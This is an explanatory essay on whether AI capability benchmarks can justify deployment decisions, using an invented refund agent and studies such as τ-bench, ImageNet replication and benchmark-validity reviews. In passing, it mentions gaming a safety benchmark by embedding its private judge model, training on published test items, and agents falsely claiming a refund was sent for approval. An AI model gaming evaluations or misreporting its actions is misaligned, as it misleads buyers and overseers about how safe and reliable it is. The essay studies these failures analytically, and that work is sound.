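# Whether capability benchmarks can support deployment and reliability decisions

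## What is a benchmark, and what is a deployment decision?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule and a test procedure, that people use to compare AI systems. Researchers built most benchmarks to measure progress and to find out which changes to a model help. The scores also reach buyers, product managers and regulators, who have to decide whether a particular AI system may do a particular piece of work. Researchers disagree about how well the scores can support these deployment decisions.

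Suppose an online shop for household goods gets about a thousand refund requests a week. A vendor offers it an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can operate other software as well as write replies. The agent would read the customer's message, look up the order, check the shop's refund policy and issue the refund, without an employee looking at the case first. The shop has never tried the agent. It has only a sheet of published scores, and the most relevant score is 450 out of 500 customer-service tasks correct. The shop and its numbers are invented, but benchmarks for such agents exist, and how they work is public.

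### What goes into a score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a retailer whose database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The retail part of the benchmark has 115 items, where an item is one task or question in a benchmark. In one item, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The retailer's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Mei wants to know how much each option would save her, and will take the one that saves more. One language model plays Mei from written instructions. Another acts as the retailer's agent, with the policy document and 15 software tools, seven of which can change the database.

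The scoring rule is a short program that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the single correct end state (here, a return of the bottle and nothing else) and checks that the agent's messages contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The item scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The conversation can otherwise take any course, which is sensible because two good support workers would also use different words.

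The rule misses things a shop would mind. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass after filing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed, which breaches the policy. Researchers at Princeton used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against a list of constraints, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, reports this result and adds that the accuracy scores alone would not have revealed it.

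An agent can make a mistake and still leave every database record correct. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), for example, includes a task in which a customer demands a refund far above the small credit the agent may offer. A larger refund needs approval from the finance department, and there is none. The agent would be wrong to promise the refund anyway or to claim that the request has gone to Finance.

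Answer keys contain errors too. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks. The researchers removed the rest for faults such as an answer key that called for cancelling a flight when the policy forbids it. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since made a broad set of fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

The procedure is everything else about how the test runs, such as the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts per item, how long the model may reason, and whether it can reach the internet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance tells evaluators to record even which company hosts the model, because the same model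 can perform materially worse on one host than on another. It also covers capability elicitation at length, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluator wants to measure. Elicitation is the right way to find out what a model can do, but a shop that will run the agent on default settings should know if the score came from tuned settings.

### The model and the system around it

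A benchmark score describes the whole system under test, which is the model together with the prompts, tools and software it runs with, though people often give only the model's name. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists both a model and a scaffold on every row. The scaffold is the program that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. In one row for the τ-bench airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 54.0% with a scaffold named HAL Generalist Agent. Two other rows list o4-mini, which scores 22% at low reasoning effort and 18% at high. This is still the right way to report a score, although those models are now old.

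*trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test environment for a refund agent with seven tools. The tool that issues refunds checks that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. It does not check whether the customer is entitled to a refund, so if the model misreads a 14-day return window as 30 days, the tool still pays. If the tool also checked eligibility, the same mistake would produce an error message instead. The shop's losses would differ between the two set-ups even though the model is identical, so a score from one is weak evidence about the other.

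When a system's parts are tested together, it is hard to separate their effects afterwards. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a live trial of a support agent that answers questions about referral programmes. The trial measured the knowledge base, tools, surrounding software and trained model together, and could not show how much each contributed. That is a limitation for a researcher but closer to an advantage for a buyer, who gets the whole system and needs a measure of how it performs.

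### How much of a score is luck

Even with every setting fixed, a score of 450 out of 500 depends partly on which tasks were drawn. If the 500 customer-service tasks were a random sample from a much larger pool, another sample of 500 might have given 443 or 456. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to estimate this variation. For a proportion correct $p$ on $n$ items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 500}$, or about 1.34 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.6 points, on either side of 90%, from roughly 87.4% to 92.6%. If somebody repeated the exercise many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the agent's true success rate over the whole pool.

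Halving the interval takes four times as many items. On a 50-item benchmark, 45 correct is also 90%, but the margin grows to about 8 points. The two o4-mini rows differ by only two tasks out of 50, which is too small a difference to support any conclusion. The formula is also unreliable on sets that small because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages over many observations. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred items because it understates the uncertainty. In the extreme case, an agent that gets 50 out of 50 has a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail.

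Related items cause a different problem. If the 500 tasks were 100 situations worded five ways each, they would provide less information than 500 separate situations. Miller recomputed the standard error for a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage and got about three times what the simple formula gives. An increase of the same proportion would raise the shop's 2.6 points to about 8.

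All of this assumes that the questions were drawn at random. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, from February 2026, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse when a result is given as a single percentage. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar questions, and its interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the difference in generalized accuracy is too uncertain to show which is better. Generalized accuracy is closer to the shop's problem, since the shop doesn't care about these 500 questions in particular. The usual way of estimating it treats the questions as a random sample from that universe.

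Benchmark items are rarely sampled at random. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, and a further 27.0% did so in part. The most common method, used in 55.2%, was to define a space of tasks and choose items from it by judgement. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

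Benchmark items are not usually a random sample of tasks, probably more for practical reasons than from carelessness. A random sample needs a list to draw from, and nobody has a list of all customer-service tasks, let alone all reasoning problems. Designers also want items with properties that a random draw would not guarantee. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes them picking questions that span a range of difficulty, are clearly answerable and have a verifiable answer. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome could be correct. This makes automatic scoring possible but removes the muddled requests that real customers send.

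A benchmark built from real traffic can still leave out part of that traffic. The offline benchmark in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* consists of real requests, but only those that an earlier bot had passed on to human operators, so it excludes those the bot handled alone.

Choosing items deliberately is useful because a random sample of refund requests might contain very few of the rare cases that cost the most. But the percentage of items the agent gets right then no longer estimates how often it will be right in deployment. The environment in *trajectory-judge* has six refund scenarios, and in four of them the correct action is to escalate (such as when the purchase is outside the return window or the order belongs to someone else). An agent that escalated every request without reading it would be right in four of the six scenarios, but only about one time in ten in a shop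 where nine in ten requests are valid.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do under favourable test conditions. Reliability is how dependably it performs as required, over repeated use in stated conditions. Engineers have long distinguished the two, and the international standard that Princeton University cites in its comment to NIST similarly defines reliability as doing what the user requires, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions.

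One refund is enough to show the difference. A customer sends back an €80 lamp, and the policy says to deduct a 10% restocking fee. Give the agent this same case ten times. Seven times it refunds €72, and three times it forgets the fee and refunds €80. Nobody who watched the seven good runs would deny that the agent can apply a restocking fee. The shop still cannot count on it to do so, and a benchmark that ran the case only once would most likely have recorded a plain success. (Measures based on repeated runs exist for this purpose.)

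There is more to reliability than repeatability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and divide it into four parts. For the refund agent they come to something like this:

- Consistency: the same request gets the same outcome on Monday and on Thursday.
- Robustness: "send my money back" works as well as "I would like a refund", and a slow database does not derail the case.
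- Predictability: when the agent reports that it is sure, it is usually right, so the shop can send the doubtful cases to staff.
- Safety: when the agent does get something wrong, the damage is small. Overpaying by €8 is tolerable in a way that refunding a stranger's order is not.

Rabanser and colleagues treat all four as independent of capability. A very capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be dependable within a narrow range of work. This is right up to a point, but it also means that an agent that fails the same task every time counts as perfectly consistent. In Princeton University's results for the airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a higher consistency score than one with 78.5%. No shop would call the weaker agent reliable, and it doesn't meet the engineering definition either, because that definition includes the words "as required", so a reliable agent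 has to be correct as well as consistent.

### The decisions, and who makes them

A deployment decision is a choice to release, buy, permit, restrict or withdraw a system for a stated use. The last four words matter, because the same agent might be fine for answering questions about delivery times and unfit for paying out money. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, phrase the typical question as whether a model is safe to deploy "for my use case and context", and they define benchmarks by that purpose, where an earlier definition had researchers using them to compare methods. Around the refund agent there are at least five such decisions:

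- Releasing the model in the first place. This falls to the developer, sometimes under outside rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires model evaluations to show that their results hold beyond the test conditions, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.
- Choosing between models. The vendor's engineers do this when they build the agent, and the shop does it again when it compares vendors. Miller opens with a case of this sort, in which two fictional models are up for deployment and one is ahead on a mathematics benchmark but behind on two others. What the chooser needs is a ranking, the order in which the benchmark places the systems.
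- Approving a use. Somebody at the shop, probably whoever answers for the refund budget, has to say whether the agent may issue refunds at all. In banking or medicine a regulator may have a say as well. A ranking is not enough here, because the best agent on the list could still be too poor for the job. The approver needs the score level, the absolute value of the score.
- Setting the amount of human review. The shop's support manager could have staff approve every refund, or only those above €50, or could check a sample afterwards, or nothing. Princeton University's comment makes the point that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person and still be inadequate for working alone.
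- Restricting or withdrawing the agent. The shop can do this, and so can the vendor, or a regulator with the power to intervene. By then complaints and payment records are available as evidence. Benchmark scores may come back into it if the vendor replaces the underlying model, since the old records describe a system that no longer exists.

The people who run the tests often don't know the people who make these choices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft guidance in January 2026, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. It separately lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as users of evaluation reports. The person at the shop who has to approve the refund agent is one of these users, and may never have seen any of the 500 items.

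## How do benchmarks for improving models differ from benchmarks for deciding on their use?

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces benchmarks to tests of computer hardware, which helped buyers choose among a growing range of machines. Public bodies in particular had to compare vendors fairly. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a standard test for speech-to-text systems. Researchers took up the idea, which let them check whether a change had helped without waiting for an occasional formal evaluation. Buyers are now adopting tests that researchers have since shaped for their own purposes.

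### Two definitions

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) gives a widely used definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which together represent some task or ability, and which a community of researchers has adopted as "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". McGregor and colleagues change only the last part of this definition, so that a benchmark is instead "consumed by users to inform their decision making".

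The new ending replaces the researcher with anyone who has a decision to make. It also shifts the evaluation from methods to finished systems. A method is a way of building models, such as a network design or a training recipe, but the shop with the refund agent buys one finished system.

Under the older definition, a benchmark succeeds once researchers adopt it and can compare their work. A popular benchmark can still fail under the newer definition if it misleads readers about what a system can safely do. McGregor and colleagues define a benchmark's own reliability as its ability to inform real decisions without failures in a stated operating context for a specified time. They don't want every benchmark rebuilt to this standard, because some changes that help decision-makers would make a benchmark less useful to science.

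### Who reads the score, and who pays for a mistake

Michael Scriven named this difference in 1967, when he separated formative from summative evaluation in an essay on judging school curricula. Formative evaluation is done during development to improve the thing being evaluated, while summative evaluation is done at the end to judge whether it works. An author who tries a draft chapter on one class and rewrites the confusing pages is doing formative evaluation. When an education authority decides whether to adopt the finished textbook, its evaluation is summative.

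Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate* (2026), applies the distinction to AI benchmarks. The essay asks who acts on a score, and whether they read it as a comparison or as a level. For the refund agent the combinations look like this:

| Who acts on the score | Reads it as a comparison | Reads it as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The team building the agent | Is this week's version better than last week's? | Has it reached our own bar for release? |
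| Someone outside the team | Which vendor's agent is ahead? | Is it good enough to issue refunds? |

Formative use usually belongs in the top left cell and summative use in the bottom right. Problems arise when someone reuses a score from one cell in another without new evidence, for instance when the shop treats an agent's place at the top of a list as approval. The cells are only a rough guide, because the standard depends on the purpose. A vendor's release gate, for example, is a summative judgement even though insiders make it.

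The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the vendor's engineers misread a score, they waste a training cycle pursuing an improvement that wasn't there, but if the shop misreads one, customers who had no part in the test get the wrong refunds. Koyejo concludes that formative work can run on a rough signal, even a partly gamed one. That seems right for a single team but less so for a whole field, where, as the essay also recognises, a distorted ranking could send everybody after the wrong improvements for years.

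Regulators need the strongest evidence and have the fewest ways to make up for weak evidence. A shop that distrusts a benchmark score can run the agent on a few hundred refunds, have staff check each one, and then decide whether to use it. A regulator usually can't do that. It can act after deployment, through audits, recalls and liability, or it can demand public, standardised evidence in advance, but companies will then optimise for the required score. Koyejo points out that certificates providing such strong evidence exist in narrow regimes such as aviation and medical devices, but that nobody has a general one for open-ended AI systems.

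### Design choices that pull apart

A researcher comparing two models learns almost nothing from an item that both get right, so research benchmarks favour hard items. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Its organisers tested every candidate question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This leaves plenty of room for later models to improve, but it also makes scores depend on which models were available for the filtering. A refund benchmark built the same way would leave out the ordinary refunds that models already handle correctly.

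Hard items can also mislead a buyer about which system is better. Suppose 900 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests are routine and 100 are difficult. Agent A handles all the routine requests and 40 of the difficult ones. Agent B handles 80 of the difficult ones but gets 5% of the routine ones wrong. On a benchmark made only of difficult requests, B would score 80% and A 40%, but in the shop A gets 940 requests right and B gets 935. To decide whether to approve an agent, the shop would want a benchmark of typical requests, mixed in roughly the proportions it receives.

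The two purposes also conflict over whether to publish the test items. Researchers want open data so that they can reproduce each other's results and study individual failures, which often suggest what to change in a model or its training. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, encourages benchmark creators to publish their data for the same reason. But a developer who has the items can train on them, by accident or on purpose, and then the score no longer measures how well the model does on unfamiliar work.

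McGregor and colleagues use AILuminate, a safety benchmark intended partly for business decisions, to show why confidentiality matters. AILuminate uses a language model to assess whether responses are safe, and its makers keep that model private. A developer who obtained it could build it into a product, block every response it marked as unsafe, and get a perfect score.

Outsiders can't check the items in a confidential benchmark. Hardy and colleagues interviewed a software developer who had read through the questions in MMLU, a popular public multiple-choice benchmark, and found many of them irrelevant and some plainly wrong. A buyer who relies on confidential items has to trust the people who wrote them, or an auditor who has seen them.

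Averages suit research because a gain in any category counts as progress, but the person approving a shop's refund agent may care more about its worst category. An agent that is right 90% of the time might fail one request in ten in every category, or it might handle nearly everything except gift returns and fail almost all of those. The second agent is easier to manage because staff can take over gift returns, but a single average wouldn't show which agent the shop had. A research scientist on the product side told Hardy and colleagues that their team rarely reports just one number, because one measure often improves while another gets worse, though the developers would prefer a single number to optimise.

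The two purposes still have a lot in common. McGregor and colleagues assess benchmarks on five properties and see a conflict between the purposes only over longevity, meaning how long the results stay usable. Researchers and decision-makers both need correct scoring, consistent results, adequate coverage and documentation that a reader can follow. The talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* criticises many benchmarks for not reporting how their developers turned the concept they claim to test into specific test items. Without that information, researchers can't tell what has improved and buyers can't tell what the system is good at.

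The agreement over coverage is probably weaker than McGregor and colleagues suggest. Everyone wants a benchmark to cover what it is named for, but a researcher may be content with good coverage of an ability, such as following a written policy, while the shop needs coverage of its own mix of requests. Scoring errors can also matter more to a buyer than to a researcher. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores about 95% and falls short for a buyer who requires 98%. The ranking of the agents may well stay the same, although Koyejo cites an audit in which faulty tasks changed the rankings too.

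### A test of ranking and score level

Image recognition provides some of the best evidence that models can keep their ranking when their scores change. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the task is to say which of 1,000 categories each one shows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it. They took new photographs from Flickr, the original source, limited them to a similar period, and gave crowd workers much the same instructions as the first time. They chose 10,000 of the photographs that the workers accepted, ten per category, and tested models from a decade of research on them.

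Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point either way. Yet the models stayed in almost the same order. The top model slipped to third and the fourth rose to first, with both at 72.2% after rounding. The model in 21st place stayed there, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning, was 64th on both tests. A straight line described the relationship well:

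$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in percent. A model at 80% on the old test would be expected to get about 68.6% on the new one, and a model at 70% about 57.5%.

Recht and colleagues' leading explanation for the drop is that the new photographs were a little harder. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the later models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, and gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, the gains were slightly larger on the new test, by a factor of 1.11. This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, because a constant loss for all models would look the same.

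They supported this by building three test sets from the same pool of photographs, which differed in how readily crowd workers had agreed that an image showed its category. In the easiest set, where an average of 93% of workers had picked each image, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower in the set averaging 85%, and 11.8 points lower in the set averaging 73%, which matches the original test most closely on this measure. The researchers had checked all three sets by hand and removed mislabelled images. Changing how the photographs were chosen therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, more than the whole spread among the convolutional networks (the standard type of image model) that came after AlexNet.

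A buyer who required 75% accuracy for deployment would have accepted the best model based on the original test and rejected it based on the repeat, even though the model had not changed. But a researcher comparing network designs would have reached nearly the same conclusions from either test.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Give each image a difficulty $\tau$ and each model a skill $s$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

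$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If two models have skills of 2 and 1.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, they score about 86% and 76% when the mean difficulty is 0.5, and about 76% and 64% when it is 1. Both scores fall, but their order can't change because the more skilled model is ahead at every difficulty. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a single number can describe each model's skill and that an image is equally difficult for every model.

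### Why language models may behave differently

Those assumptions are harder to defend for language models. Most of the ImageNet models had learned from the same set of training images, whereas language models learn from enormous collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect, so one model may have been trained on the tested task far more than another. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt compares this to ranking students who prepared for an exam to different degrees. New questions don't remove the advantage if they test the same skill.

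Language models also do many different tasks, and benchmarks often merge the results into one ranking. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this sort can change the order at the top. A small invented case shows how. A leaderboard ranks refund agents by their average place on refunds, exchanges and address changes. Agent A beats agent B on the first two tasks and loses on address changes, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 against 1.67. Two more agents then join. They come last on refunds and exchanges, but on address changes they finish between B and A. This pushes A down to fourth on that task and its average place to 2, while B stays at 1.67 and now leads. Neither agent has changed. (Averaging accuracies instead of places avoids this problem, but somebody still has to decide how much each task should count.)

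Recht and colleagues tested only image classifiers and suggested that others investigate language tasks. Koyejo calls their result a "proof of possibility". For somebody choosing a refund agent today, it shows little more than that rankings can be stable. Whether a particular ranking is stable needs its own evidence. The warning about score levels applies more readily. Even careful researchers couldn't reproduce the score levels of a photograph test by repeating the method used to build it, so a shop has little reason to expect that an agent scoring 90% on somebody else's customer-service tasks will score 90% on the shop's own.

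### How people use the scores at work

Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. The researchers tagged 18 passages in the transcripts as comparing models and only three as relying on a benchmark to decide for or against a use.

In academic research, a better score was often enough by itself. One team leader said that a paper which doesn't beat the benchmark doesn't get published. In product work, by contrast, a software developer had watched colleagues make minor code changes because of benchmark results but had never seen anyone base a launch decision on them. Another participant became "very nervous" when people proposed doing so. A policy researcher explained that informing policy requires knowing what systems can do in absolute terms, and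 that relative comparisons are much easier to get. Product and policy staff often found benchmarks inadequate even when organisations had built them in-house for a specific task.

An AI engineer gave the example of several models that score between 70% and 80% on a benchmark of legal work. A firm can't tell from those scores alone whether to rely on the models or wait until they reach 95% or 99%. It might matter if human lawyers get 60% on the same test, but the models' scores don't include that. A senior engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but much less useful for judging which of two people is healthier.

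For the participants, a low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it released, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. This makes sense because benchmarks usually test systems under favourable conditions. A refund agent that fails well-specified requests is unlikely to do better with muddled ones. But this reasoning only works if the benchmark's items resemble the job and its answer keys are right. A poor result on *Humanity's Last Exam* would be no reason to reject an agent that only has to apply a returns policy.

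Speech recognition was an exception to the general dissatisfaction. Participants who worked on it trusted its standard metric, the word error rate, because counting wrongly transcribed words is close to what a user of a transcript cares about. Even so, one of them wanted people to spend a couple of hours trying to break the system.

Nineteen interviews can't establish how common these views are. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and participants' recommendations, most participants were men, and few had decided against using benchmarks altogether. The models have also changed a great deal since 2024. Finally, the interviews record opinions, and a product team could be wrong to distrust a test that predicts well.

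### The case for benchmarks

Hardt thinks benchmarks have worked, though he accepts nearly all the usual criticisms, including that they encourage gaming and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test sets away. Instead, they published them online and competed on them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 still largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets, even though so much reuse should have made the results worthless.

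Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main model designs from the ImageNet era on it from scratch and found that they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than accuracy figures, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

This strongly supports benchmarks under Raji and colleagues' definition. The ImageNot researchers retrained every design, so the ranking of methods carried over, but a shop buys a model that somebody has already trained. The same gap affects Hardt's suggested remedy for language models. He would give them all the same task-specific training before the test so that unequal preparation no longer matters. This compares the underlying models more fairly, but the shop would use the model without the extra training. Quanta Magazine's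 *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarizes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

A fixed test can also settle arguments that reputation and demonstrations can't. Quanta Magazine gives two examples. In 1987 DARPA's first speech benchmark showed that the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, a result unwelcome to much of the field. In 2012 ImageNet surprised the field by showing that a neural network was far ahead of its rivals.

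Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) makes a broader case. Most of its questions are about the direction of AI as a whole, including whether AI can do AI research, whether systems can learn from repeated attempts at a task, and whether the gap between leading and trailing models is the same in every field. A buyer's private trial can't answer these questions because it covers one system in one place, but public benchmarks can sometimes answer them at least partly. Epoch AI says that cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably giving cause for alarm before a serious incident occurred. It also uses a board-game benchmark to check whether systems learn on the fly, and has so far seen little such learning. This matters for release decisions because tests before release can't establish an upper limit on what a system will do if it keeps improving in use.

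Epoch AI also reports that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across subjects that seem unrelated. Nobody is sure why, but it could reflect some general ability or developers working on every subject at once. If the pattern extends to customer service, a shop can learn something about a refund agent from tests unrelated to refunds, though not how many refunds the agent will get wrong. A shop facing thirty vendors could use public scores, rather than sales demonstrations, to drop the weakest, and then have its staff run trials of the best three or four. For that, the ranking only needs to be roughly right.

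One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* calls the present "a golden age of benchmarking". The speaker argues that there is more to find out about more capable models, so benchmarks may provide more information in total than they used to, even if they answer a shrinking share of the questions people have.

The question on the list closest to the shop's own is whether AI can do somebody's job. Epoch AI acknowledges that most benchmarks so far test narrow tasks such as fixing bugs or writing reports. The Remote Labor Index comes closer by using real projects from freelancing platforms and having human graders compare the AI's work with a person's. Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, goes further. Epoch AI expects more tests like it, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks. A café with real customers is much closer to the conditions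 in which somebody would have to approve such an agent, but it is a poor way to rank agents because no two can serve the same customers on the same day.

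## When does a score settle a decision?

The shop can use the vendor's score of 450 out of 500 to make a decision about refunds only if it accepts four claims: that the grading was correct, that the items measure what the benchmark is supposed to measure (such as applying a written policy), that the results hold for the shop's own customers and software, and that this level of performance justifies letting the agent pay out money.

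The chain comes from educational testing, where Michael Kane set out a version with four steps called scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains it for people who assess medical staff. Suppose a trainee doctor performs procedures on a simulator and an examiner marks them. The examiner assumes that each mark reflects what the trainee did (scoring), that a handful of marks reflects how the trainee would do on anything the test might have included (generalization), that performance on the test reflects work on real patients (extrapolation), and that the results justify letting the trainee work alone (decision). Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. Generalization is harder for benchmarks named after broad abilities, such as reasoning, because somebody first has to define what the ability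 includes.

For the refund agent, the claims could fail in ways like these:

| Claim | How it could fail | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was correct | The answer key approves a refund that the policy forbids | People recheck a sample of items and transcripts |
| The items measure the claimed property | The agent passes by knowing how most retailers treat returns, without using the policy in front of it | Scores agree with other tests of policy-following, and the agent's answers change when the policy does |
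| The results extend to the intended use | The shop's customers send vaguer requests than the simulated ones | A trial on the shop's own past requests |
| The performance justifies the action | The errors are few but expensive | The cost of each kind of error, set against the cost of the present arrangement |

Samuel Messick's 1989 framework instead sorts evidence by kind: where the items came from, whether the recorded answers reflect what the candidate did, how the items relate to each other, how scores relate to other measures, and what consequences the test has. Cook and Hatala find that this list gives too little guidance on which evidence to collect first. Kane addresses this by writing down the whole chain of reasoning from score to decision and testing its most doubtful assumptions. *The interpretation-use argument* reports that critics have called his approach impractical because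 it is so flexible.

Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for missing evidence on another. A thousand more items would narrow the margin of error on the vendor's score without showing that the items resemble the shop's requests. Small doubts about each claim also add up to a larger doubt about the whole. If the shop is 90% sure of each of the four claims, and its doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

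### One test, several uses

Cook and Hatala illustrate the decision step with the prostate-specific antigen test, a blood test whose results are consistent and strongly associated with prostate cancer. By 2016 doctors no longer widely recommended it for screening. Antigen levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers the test detects often doesn't improve outcomes. The same test is still useful for monitoring men after treatment, so its validity depends on the decision as well as on the test.

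Not everyone accepts this. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe a rival view on which validity belongs to the test itself, for example because the property it measures causes the scores. They side with Kane, and write the relationship as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ stands for the assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion somebody wants to draw. The formula is close to a truism, but it forces people to write down $A$. Their procedure is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and then cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. The shop might start with "this agent can handle refunds" and end with "this agent can handle refunds under €50 on unopened goods".

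### Measuring the right property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* gives an example from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented a score of 87% as evidence of its model's graduate-level reasoning. A user might take this score to mean that the model can write a research paper or help with homework. The speaker doubts even the claim about reasoning, because the questions cover only three subjects and may not require much reasoning.

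In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. To claim that a model answers multiple-choice science questions accurately, a developer mostly needs a good range of such questions. A claim about general reasoning also needs evidence that the scores agree with those from other reasoning tests and don't just reflect memorised facts. The same test may therefore support the narrow claim but not the broad one.

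They also point out that if a score reliably predicts a practical outcome, people can use it to predict that outcome while still disagreeing about what ability it measures. If the shop knew that higher-scoring agents make fewer refund mistakes in other shops, it wouldn't have to define policy-following. Without records of results in actual use, it has to trust that the benchmark measures what its name suggests.

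That trust is often poorly supported. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine-learning researchers tend to move from a loose idea to a test without first settling what the idea means. Bean and colleagues provide figures from a review that began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened them down to 522, and the 29 experts kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

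Of the 445 benchmarks, 21.8% did not define what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the available definitions contested, so only about 41% of all benchmarks had a widely agreed one. Few benchmarks used random sampling or statistical tests, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended was available for 53.4%.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. A benchmark can be useful for a narrow purpose without meeting every recommendation. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with its use as a test of logical reasoning, because its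 problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks by their results rather than their documentation. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did, although benchmarks that test the same ability should agree more. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

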